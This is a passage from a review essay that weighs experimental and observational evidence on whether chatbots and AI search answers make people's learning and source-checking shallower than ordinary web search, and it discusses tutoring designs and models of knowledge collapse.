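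Someone who has let a chatbot write her sentences will find them hard to quote but may still know the subject. Marois and colleagues similarly criticize the study for concentrating on exact quotations, and for not reporting all the questions in full. The brain recordings can also be interpreted in different ways. Divekar and colleagues accept that chatbot users' brains may be less active, but argue that people could reach a similar understanding with less mental work. Lower activity is a sign of less effort, but it doesn't show whether less effort means less learning, which the other experiments were designed to test.

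### Using a chatbot and a search engine together

Most people can use both a chatbot and a search engine. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, compared three groups of 32 vocational students. The first used only ChatGPT, the second used only Bing, and the third had both in separate browser tabs. The students worked on a workplace problem about the rules for after-sales service in online shopping, then had ten minutes for a similar problem with different evidence. The researchers told all the students to check important claims, and used eye tracking to measure how long they looked at information about sources.

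The ChatGPT group finished fastest, found the work easiest and trusted their tool most, but gave less attention to sources and revised their answers less often. Bing users took the longest. The students with both tools averaged 87 points on the second problem, significantly more than either of the other groups. They spent 28% of their viewing time on information about sources, and 78% of them tried to check a claim against a second source.

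This is encouraging for people who start with a chatbot and check its answers on the web. But the comparison puts the ChatGPT group at a disadvantage. These students could not open web pages, so they could check a claim only by looking at the citations ChatGPT displayed or asking it for another source. Because the score included source quality, they would probably have lost points even if they had understood the rules just as well.

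Students also kept their tools for the second problem, so the scores measure how well they worked with those tools. Ma and colleagues say the scores are not evidence of lasting ability. A student with two tools has more help than a student with one, and may produce better answers only while she has that help.

The instruction to check probably mattered a great deal. In Melumad and Yun's experiment, about three in four people ignored the links they were shown. Most of Ma and colleagues' students tried to check when a teacher-like figure told them to and the task was about getting the rules right. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that people can combine the tools well and often don't when nobody asks them to.

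### Why the results differ

One difference between the experiments is how long people spent with each tool.

| Experiment | Time with the chatbot, compared with search | What researchers measured | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Shorter | Written advice | Shorter and more generic |
| Mittal and colleagues | At least ten minutes a day for both | Knowledge test | 1.2 points lower out of 17, may be chance |
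| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | 46% longer | New arguments and reasoning | No clear difference |
| Divekar and colleagues | No clear difference | Essays written with notes | No clear difference overall |
| Marois and colleagues | 14% shorter, may be chance | Memory without help | 7 percentage points lower, may be chance |
| Ma and colleagues | Shorter | A second problem, with the tool | Worse than with both tools |

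Chatbot users did clearly worse than web search users in experiments where they spent less time, and about as well where they spent as long or longer. Part of the loss may therefore come from stopping early, which is easy to do because an AI answer looks complete. If this is the main cause, people could avoid the loss by using the time they save to ask further questions.

Time spent is probably not the only cause, though. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users spent almost 50% longer than the searchers and learned no more, which suggests that they learned less per minute. No experiment has fixed the time people spend with each tool and then tested what they know without it. Divekar and colleagues came closest, with a ten-minute limit and no clear difference in how long students took, but they had only 20 students and let them use notes.

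The studies also measured different outcomes. Melumad and Yun looked at how original the advice was, whereas the teachers in Divekar and colleagues' study graded accuracy, depth and organisation. The results could both be right, because an essay can be accurate and thorough and still closely resemble everyone else's. People who learn from a chatbot may get a sound standard account of a subject but fewer of the unusual details they would find by reading several websites.

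How much the choice between a chatbot and web search matters depends on the subject. The power grid has a standard explanation, which a chatbot gives well, and a beginner may need little else. Sources disagree about nanoparticles in sunscreen, so a learner has to see how they conflict, and a summary may have hidden the disagreement. People also disagree about school uniforms, but the arguments are so familiar that there was little to learn from either tool.

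None of these studies rewarded people for learning. Participants mostly received a fixed payment for taking part, and those in the memory experiment did not know they would be tested. These conditions resemble everyday searching more than studying for an exam or using an AI tutor designed to make students work out answers themselves.

The choice of model seems less important. The studies used models ranging from Phi-3 to GPT-5.3, and the results don't get steadily better or worse with newer ones. Melumad and Yun's experiment also shows that a summary can lead to shallower writing even when the facts are identical. Better models will make fewer mistakes and may give more useful examples, but they will also give people less reason to check the answers. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

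The search engines in these experiments are already somewhat dated. Mittal and colleagues had people hide Google's AI answers, Marois and colleagues switched them off, and Ma and colleagues used a version of Bing that had none. This was necessary for a clean comparison, but it means that "web search" here refers to a list of links that many people now see only below an AI answer. Someone who reads only Google's AI Overview is using a search engine much as Melumad and Yun's participants used a chatbot. Finding out how many people do this would require records of what they click on, because these experiments left out the AI answer.

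## Whether AI answers change how widely people look

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, collected by an app they had installed. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. In 1% of visits to pages with an overview, they clicked on a source it cited. They left the browser after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without.

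These figures alone don't show that the overviews caused the difference. Google produced one for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks a question may need only a sentence in reply, while someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its website. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same records, allowing for the kind of query and each person's habits. The difference remained, though they make no claim about its cause. They had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced an overview, so they will have misjudged what some people saw in March.

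### Hiding the AI answer

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of AI Overviews in an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people who used Google in Chrome and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of this group either noticed no change or weren't sure.

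When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 outside pages on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. Those who could see the overview opened no outside page after 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for the other group. The two groups behaved alike when a search did not trigger an overview, as expected, because the extension had nothing to hide.

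In both groups, people opened an average of about 1.3 or 1.4 pages in searches where they clicked at all (average clicks per search divided by the share of searches with a click). The overviews therefore seem to have increased the share of searches in which people opened no pages, without reducing how many they opened in the rest. In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked stayed on the page about as long with overviews as without. This is only weak evidence against shallower reading, because the searches that still led to a click may have been the ones people cared about most.

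AI Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page, and the first ordinary result lost the most. Many users of early search engines stopped after ten links, and a reader of an AI Overview can stop before reaching any links. But more than half of these searches led to no outside page even when the overview was hidden, so AI answers strengthened a habit people already had.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. Across all searches, this group clicked on an average of 0.36 outside pages per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google. Many in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this comparison is much less reliable.

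### Web pages before and after a chatbot

People who use a separate chatbot have no list of links below the answer, but they can still open a search engine or a website. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) examined how often they do this, using records from volunteers in the United States and Great Britain in February 2026. The study divided each person's activity into sessions, which ended after 30 minutes of inactivity, and compared sessions that included a chatbot with the same people's sessions that included a search engine but no chatbot.

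| Other web activity in the session | Chatbot sessions | Search sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only before the chatbot or search | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| Only after it | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Before and after, or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

About two thirds of chatbot sessions included other web activity, but in 18.3% of sessions all of it came before the first message to the chatbot, so the chatbot could not have led to it. People went to the web after their first message in just under 48% of sessions (the sum of the last two rows). Some of those visits must have been unrelated to the conversation.

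People also opened web pages more often before using a chatbot than afterwards (45.5% of sessions compared with 38.9%), whereas they opened them more often after using a search engine than before (60.2% compared with 46.7%). Perhaps they read a few pages and then asked the chatbot to explain or combine them, which would mean they had still looked at sources. But the records contain times and website names, not what people asked, so someone who read the news and then asked for an unrelated recipe would look the same.

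The exact shares are not very reliable. Sessions with no other web activity made up 51% of chatbot sessions in the United States but 21% in Britain. The overall share also changes a lot if a session ends after 15 or 60 minutes instead of 30. Iannelli and Ai, who work for Scrunch AI, don't disclose how many people they studied, and they could not observe chatbot apps on phones. Still, chatbot sessions were more self-contained than search sessions in both countries, and again in March.

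People also use chatbots to write emails and computer code, which often requires no source, so a self-contained session doesn't necessarily mean that somebody failed to check one.

### Browsing after people take up chatbots

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) asked whether people visit fewer websites once they start using chatbots. They used browsing records from the measurement company Comscore, covering 2019 to 2024. They identified 4,394 people who took up chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024, counting each person as a user from the first of three consecutive weeks of use.

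Their method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, relies on people having started at different times. Suppose Ana starts in October and Ben in January. In the autumn, Ana goes from 30 websites a week to 36, while Ben, who has not started yet, goes from 20 to 22. They treat Ben's increase of two as the effect of whatever changed for everybody, such as Christmas shopping, and attribute the other four of Ana's six extra websites to her adoption. Ana always visited more websites than Ben, but that doesn't affect the result because the method compares each of them with their own past.

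Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more different websites as soon as they adopted a chatbot. The increase shrank over the following weeks but did not disappear in the 12 weeks the researchers tracked. The number of searches also rose at first and then declined, though the later estimates are too noisy to show whether it ended up lower than before.

Adopters don't seem very unusual. In a second, smaller group of 308 volunteers, whom Gholami and colleagues began to follow in 2025, chatbot users were slightly younger than the rest and had about as many browsing sessions a week. Lasting differences of this kind would not bias the method anyway. The reason someone starts in a particular week is a bigger problem. A student who begins a dissertation in October may start using ChatGPT and visit more websites in the same week, both because of the dissertation. Gholami and colleagues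 acknowledge this possibility and adjusted for how often people checked their email, as a sign of how much they were online, but that would not account for a new dissertation.

Their definition of adoption may also have produced part of the immediate jump, because only people who used their computers three weeks in a row could meet it. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) used the same definition in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* and saw a brief rise in email, shopping and news browsing during those three weeks, which they attributed to the definition.

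Padilla and colleagues otherwise reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 2,041 adopters in Comscore's records for 2022 and 2023, and found that about 20 weeks after adoption, searches were down by more than 20% and stayed down. People asked search engines fewer questions but kept using them to reach websites they already had in mind. Traffic to the most popular websites held steady, while traffic to the small websites that make up the bottom quarter of all traffic fell by 41.8%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

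The two results conflict less than they appear to. Gholami and colleagues stopped at 12 weeks, before the fall in searches would have begun. They also counted how many different websites people visited, whereas Padilla and colleagues counted page loads. A person could visit as many small websites as before but load fewer pages on each.

Where the results do conflict, Padilla and colleagues have the safer method, because they compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. The regression that Gholami and colleagues used can also compare late adopters with early ones. Suppose Ana's extra browsing is wearing off when Ben starts using a chatbot. Even if Ben's browsing doesn't change, it rises relative to Ana's. The regression corrects for this only if early and late adopters react to chatbots in the same way. However, Padilla and colleagues studied chatbots that mostly could not search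 the web or give links, so their result may not hold for current ones. Whether chatbots lead people to visit more websites in the long run is still unsettled.

### More websites, fewer for each question

The number of websites people visit could show a lasting increase even if they check fewer sources for each question. Suppose someone looks up 20 questions a month and opens two websites for each, or 40 in all. With a chatbot, she asks 100 questions a month, opening one website for half of them and none for the rest. She now visits 50 websites a month, a quarter more than before, but her average per question has fallen from two to one half.

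Session records can't settle this either. In a study by Gholami and colleagues, volunteers who used chatbots visited about 6 websites in sessions with only a chatbot, 17 in sessions with only a search engine and 21 in sessions with both. Most of the gap between 6 and 17 arose because the search sessions were longer. When Gholami and colleagues compared sessions by the same person and adjusted for length, the number of websites visited no longer differed clearly between chatbot and search sessions. The typical search session lasted nearly two hours, so it probably covered many questions.

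Comparing search sessions can make AI answers appear to widen a search. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited 17.2 websites in sessions that included at least one AI Overview, and 12.1 in those that included none. But sessions with more searches are more likely to include an overview, and they usually include more websites too. The difference could therefore appear even if every overview reduced the number of pages people opened, as Agarwal and Sen's experiment indicates.

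In that experiment, people made about as many searches with overviews as without, but opened fewer pages per search, so their total number of clicks fell. For searches that triggered an overview, the total was about 16 in two weeks instead of 24. People who take up a chatbot may well ask many more questions, but none of these researchers counted how many sources people opened for each one. The nearest evidence is the eight-day nutrition diary, in which ChatGPT users rarely mentioned checking one source against another. Counting sources per question would require matching each page to the question that prompted it, which Gholami and colleagues may be able to do because their volunteers' records include the text of searches and conversations.

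### Opening pages that agree with each other

The number of sources matters less if they all take the same side. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people on how this can happen. In one, people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term they would use to learn more. Most terms were neutral, but the rest tended to favour what the person already believed. The correlations between beliefs and search terms were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, and only 8% said they had written their term to confirm a belief.

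Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for a one-sided term, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups had different opinions afterwards on all six topics. In a laboratory version, 52% of students who had looked up the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had looked up its risks.

One-sided questions to ChatGPT also pushed opinions apart, even though its answers acknowledged the opposing view. An AI-assisted version of Bing sometimes rewrote one-sided queries, changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", for example, but one-sided queries about caffeine still pushed opinions apart. These were early systems, and newer ones may answer such questions more evenly.

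The wording of a search explains only part of why people keep their opinions. In another study, 751 people looked up caffeine on Google, some with their own search terms and the rest with the balanced term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own terms, each one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. Among those who used the balanced term, it still predicted a 0.55-point difference.

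People who searched twice about caffeine stayed at least as close to their original opinions as people who searched only once. The study was small, with 130 participants, but it shows why opening more pages may not broaden what someone learns if every search starts from the same assumption.

Leung and Urminsky found that broader chatbot answers changed people's opinions. They built two versions of a chatbot and had 793 people ask one of them how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other had instructions to cover several perspectives in the same number of words. People who used the broader version ended up with a more positive view of ageing and found the answers just as useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky did not test whether this view was more accurate, and they expect less effect on topics where people hold strong convictions. But if the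 broader version described the perspectives fairly, its users saw more sides of the question without opening more pages.

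## Whether the effect should grow with conversational AI

The fourth step of the argument is that if web search made people's learning shallower by making information easier to reach, chatbots should make it shallower still, because they make information even easier to reach.

At first sight, there is a strong case that chatbots should harm learning more than search engines do. Both reduce the time it takes to get an answer, but chatbots also do much of the judging and combining of information. Giebl's experiments suggest that this kind of work on the material helps people learn more than the effort of searching does.

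In Azzopardi's economic model, the best number of sources to examine per query depends on how long a query takes compared with examining a source. A chatbot user can type "why?" in a second, because the earlier messages supply the context, but to check a source she has to leave the conversation, find the right passage and read it. If a query takes a web searcher as long as a source, but a question takes a chatbot user only a quarter as long as a source, then with b at 0.55 the best number of sources is 4.5 per query for the web searcher and about 1.1 per question for the chatbot user. If the chatbot user stops once she has gathered as much information as the web searcher, she asks about three times as many questions and opens about a fifth fewer sources in total.

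The real drop in sources opened could be larger than the model predicts, because the model assumes that a question yields nothing unless the searcher opens a source. A chatbot's answer is useful by itself, and the more useful it is, the less a source adds. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people opened fewer pages when Google showed an AI answer, which supports the prediction about sources. But they made about as many searches as before, so the experiment doesn't support the prediction about questions, though it tested AI Overviews rather than conversations.

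### Removing a different kind of work

Search engines locate sources but leave people to combine them, so people still learn how to do that. They may not learn it if a chatbot combines the sources for them. The effects of search engines are therefore weak evidence about the effects of chatbots. Extrapolating from one to the other treats all effort as one quantity that keeps falling.

Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The calculator analogy*, divide work with a tool into framing the problem, transforming the inputs, and interpreting the result. A chatbot can do all three, while a calculator only transforms the inputs. It can add and divide the numbers on a restaurant bill, but the person using it has to know which numbers to add and why to divide.

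Calculators did not cause the general loss of skill that some teachers feared in the 1970s. Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found small to moderate and mostly positive effects on mathematical learning. When students practised with calculators but took tests without them, they gained little but did not fall behind. These findings are reassuring about tools that take over one stage of the work, but much less so about a tool that can take over every stage.

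If web search and chatbots save people different kinds of effort, we can't infer the size of chatbots' effect on learning from the size of web search's. Chatbots may still make learning shallower, but the case for that has to rest on evidence about chatbots, such as Melumad and Yun's finding that people wrote shallower advice after reading a summary than after reading the same facts on separate pages.

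### Web search as the harder option

Before chatbots, researchers usually treated web search as the easy option. Chen and colleagues compared it with a library, and Storm and colleagues compared it with answering from memory. In newer studies, it is the demanding option. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less with an AI assistant. Their comparison group used documentation and web search, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin (2025), in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, likewise review earlier work in which people with a search engine did the deeper research.

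Web search can be easier than a library and harder than a chatbot, so the two sets of results are compatible. But we can't combine them to show a trend. Suppose that people score 70 on a test after studying in a library, 65 after searching the web and 60 after using a chatbot. Learning then falls with each new tool. If people instead score 65 after using either the library or the web, and 60 after using a chatbot, the newer studies would find the same five-point loss, but web search would have done no harm. We can't tell from the older studies which is true, because they didn't test what people understood after a library search and after a web search.

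Someone who believes in the trend could reply that a steady decline would look like this to people living through it, since each generation compares the new tool to the one it grew up with. That may be right, but only an experiment comparing all the tools could show it. The change in the standard of comparison is also a mild reason for caution about the present alarm about conversational AI, because if searching the web now counts as careful study, some of the 2008 warnings about it were probably exaggerated.

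### Cheap follow-up questions

Chatbots also make it easier to learn about a subject in depth. A pupil who reads on a web page that ice crystals in a cloud become charged, and doesn't see why, may be stuck. With a chatbot she can ask why, and then ask for a simpler explanation.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows how much may depend on what people ask. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Shen did the research as a fellow there. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. Half could use an assistant running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could write all the code if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

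The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15%. The programmers with the assistant were not clearly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing to it. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

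Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
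| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows, who asked for explanations, averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. Those who asked for explanations scored slightly higher than the group without AI, which scored around 65%, but they chose how to use the assistant and may have been better or more interested programmers to begin with. A fairer comparison would be with the better half of the group without AI. If that half averaged 80% and the weaker half 50%, the people who asked for explanations would have lost 11 points by using AI.

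*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes similar contrasts in larger samples. Contractor and Reyes gave an AI assistant to some of 211 people and found that it raised their scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 34th percentile. The loss was mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

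These comparisons have the same weakness, because people again chose what to ask. In Tärning and colleagues' study, 118 first-year computer science students also chose whether to write a report alone, have a chatbot revise their own draft, or have a chatbot write the report and approve it themselves. The next day they took a supervised exam on the same concepts, and the three groups did about equally well. Final grades were slightly higher for students who had a chatbot revise their draft and slightly lower for those who had it write the report, but both differences could be due to chance.

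Making follow-up questions easy to ask therefore does seem to help the people who ask them. But many people don't ask them, and Shen and Tamkin's participants had little reason to, since they were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as they could. Four of them began by asking questions but handed the coding over to the AI before the 35 minutes were up.

### Designing the effort back in

A designer can also make a chatbot give hints instead of answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They used GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then took an exam on similar problems without help.

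The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their books and notes, others had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a tutoring version whose instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes, and a rule against ever revealing the full answer. In this table, each chatbot's score is the average for books and notes plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

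| | Books and notes | Plain GPT-4 | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did much better in practice than pupils with books, but 17% worse in the exam. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and they did not think they had learned any less. Pupils with the tutoring version more than doubled their practice scores and believed they had done better in the exam, but they did about the same as pupils with books. The tutoring version both withheld answers and made sure that the hints were right, so we can't tell how much each change helped to prevent the drop in exam scores.

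This matters for forecasts because plain GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. A newer model would make far fewer mistakes, so if mistakes caused the harm, it should mostly have disappeared by now. Bastani and colleagues think that copying caused it instead, because faulty reasoning in the chatbot's answers lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. This is less certain than they suggest. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, they estimate an exam loss of 3.5 percentage points, about two thirds of the overall loss, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no loss.

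*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable trial, which also used GPT-4. In a Harvard physics course with 194 students, each student was due to have one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around active exercises. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 3.5 with the class and 4.5 with the AI tutor, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. The median student spent 49 minutes on the tutor lesson, compared with an hour in class. The tutor took students through each problem one part at a time and could draw on worked solutions.

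The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Students took the test straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. The analysis also includes 174 scores from the class but only 142 from the tutor. If less committed students skipped the lesson at home, the tutor would look more effective than it was, though the advantage remained when Kestin and colleagues allowed for earlier exam results. Even with these doubts, the trial is strong evidence against the strongest form of the fourth step, in which making information any easier to get must reduce learning. These students got explanations more easily than they could in a class and apparently learned more, because the tutor still made them do the problems.

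But guardrails don't always help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys trials that ended with a test taken without AI. In one, unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access raised them by 0.13, a gain that could be due to chance. In a programming trial, students who used either ChatGPT or a tutor called Iris did better on an exercise than students without AI, but learned no more. Restrictions may block useful explanations as well as ready-made answers.

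Even a well-designed tutor works only if people use it. The Turkish pupils used the researchers' laptops, which opened straight into the tutoring program, and staff watched to make sure nobody went to another site. A pupil at home who wants the answer can close the tutor and open an ordinary chatbot.

### Why pooled results don't settle it

Meta-analyses of AI in education mostly report that it helps students, often by a large amount, but these averages need to be treated with care. In the best-known example, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT in 2025 and reported that it improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, a critique, found many errors in the numbers they had taken from those studies. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, as GovTech reported, and its *Retraction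 Note* says that Wang and Fan did not respond to letters about the decision.

A more careful review, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026), gives a smaller and much less certain estimate. It found 66 randomised trials with 4,911 students. In the 12 trials that tested chatbot-style learning aids on theoretical knowledge, students with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher (margin of error 0.13 to 0.94). Lai and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as very low. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, and none measured whether students later treated patients better.

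Reviews in other subjects have found related problems. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, reports that study quality was mixed and that few researchers had published their plans in advance. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found that smaller studies reported larger effects on knowledge, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Its main finding held up under further checks. In mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review, found weak evidence against this kind of publication bias.

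The larger problem is that these trials mostly compare AI with ordinary teaching, while the fourth step compares AI with web search. A course that adds a chatbot often changes the exercises and the feedback as well. A large average benefit would show that teachers can use chatbots well, but not what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question that she used to type into Google.

### What a whole society knows

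Cheap answers might also narrow what people know collectively, even if each person learns as much as before. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, examines this with a simulation. It treats knowledge as a roughly bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges, and works like this:

1. In each round, 25 people decide whether to pay full price for a sample from anywhere on the curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing.
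2. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.
3. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so rare ideas become more valuable when others neglect them.
4. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, takes public knowledge to be the whole truth, and searches only within it.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as the others, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is more than four times.) People sometimes paid extra for rare ideas, especially when they quickly learned their value, but not enough to prevent the narrowing.

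The result depends mainly on how much the AI leaves out. In the standard version, AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which is the middle 55% of an ordinary bell curve. When the limit is two standard deviations, the AI omits only about 5% and the effect is minimal. The result also depends on new generations arriving. Without them, public knowledge loses its extremes once and then stays stable instead of collapsing. The low price only determines how many people choose the AI.

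It is unclear whether real chatbots leave out that much. Peterson had two small early models, Phi-2 and Llama 2, list twenty languages a hundred times each. Italian appeared 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. But a list of twenty has to leave out nearly all languages, and someone who asks for sign languages will get them. A chatbot that searches the web may also find rare ideas that a small model would never produce unprompted.

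In a later model, AI can do harm even if it leaves nothing out. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that people who work on their own problems also add a little to what everybody knows, as a programmer does when she posts her solution online. An AI that gives good personal advice removes the reason to do that work. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can make them worse off, because shared knowledge declines and may pass a tipping point.

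In this model, better AI makes the problem worse, which is the clearest theoretical support for the fourth step. A critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), points out that the collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI helps them, which nobody has measured. The critique does cite a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. That fits the model, but some of the missing posts may have been questions that users had already answered many times.

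### Three forecasts

The effect could grow with every new tool, level off, or vary between people, with some learning more and others less. Researchers could check each forecast with tests taken without AI.

| Forecast | What the tests should show |
|---|---|
| Steady worsening | Scores fall further with each faster and more accurate model |
| Levelling off | Scores fall when chatbots replace web search, then stay about the same with later models |
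| Split | The average changes little, but scores spread out according to how people use the chatbot |

The evidence so far gives the least support to a steady worsening with newer models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, found no significant difference between studies using ChatGPT-3.5 and those using ChatGPT-4. Results from experiments comparing chatbots with web search did not get steadily worse with newer models either. But the studies differed in many other ways, and both ChatGPT versions are old, so these comparisons could have missed a moderate trend.

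The effect will probably level off for quick factual questions, because almost no work is left to remove. People with a chatbot already needed only about 20 seconds for the question about the first woman in space, so the next tool can save them at most that much time. The effect has more room to grow on larger tasks, where a tool can still take over the planning and the choice of what to ask. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers spent several minutes on a single message, rereading the instructions and rewording their question, and may have learned something from this. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with tools that complete code automatically or carry out whole tasks, since people using those tools don't need to write such messages.

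The trials in which people who asked for explanations did well and people who asked for solutions did badly support a split between people. Bastani and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They found that the plain chatbot had no significant effect on the spread of pupils' exam scores, and little sign that it affected some kinds of pupils more than others. The split might therefore be between occasions rather than people. The programmers who began with questions handed over the coding within the same half hour, and a student may do the same when a deadline gets close.

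Researchers could distinguish between these forecasts by randomly assigning people to ask only for explanations or only for solutions, giving some of them an older model and others a newer one, and testing everyone without help a few weeks later. If people told to ask for explanations did no better than those told to ask for solutions, the differences in the earlier trials were probably due to differences between the people, not the kind of question they asked.
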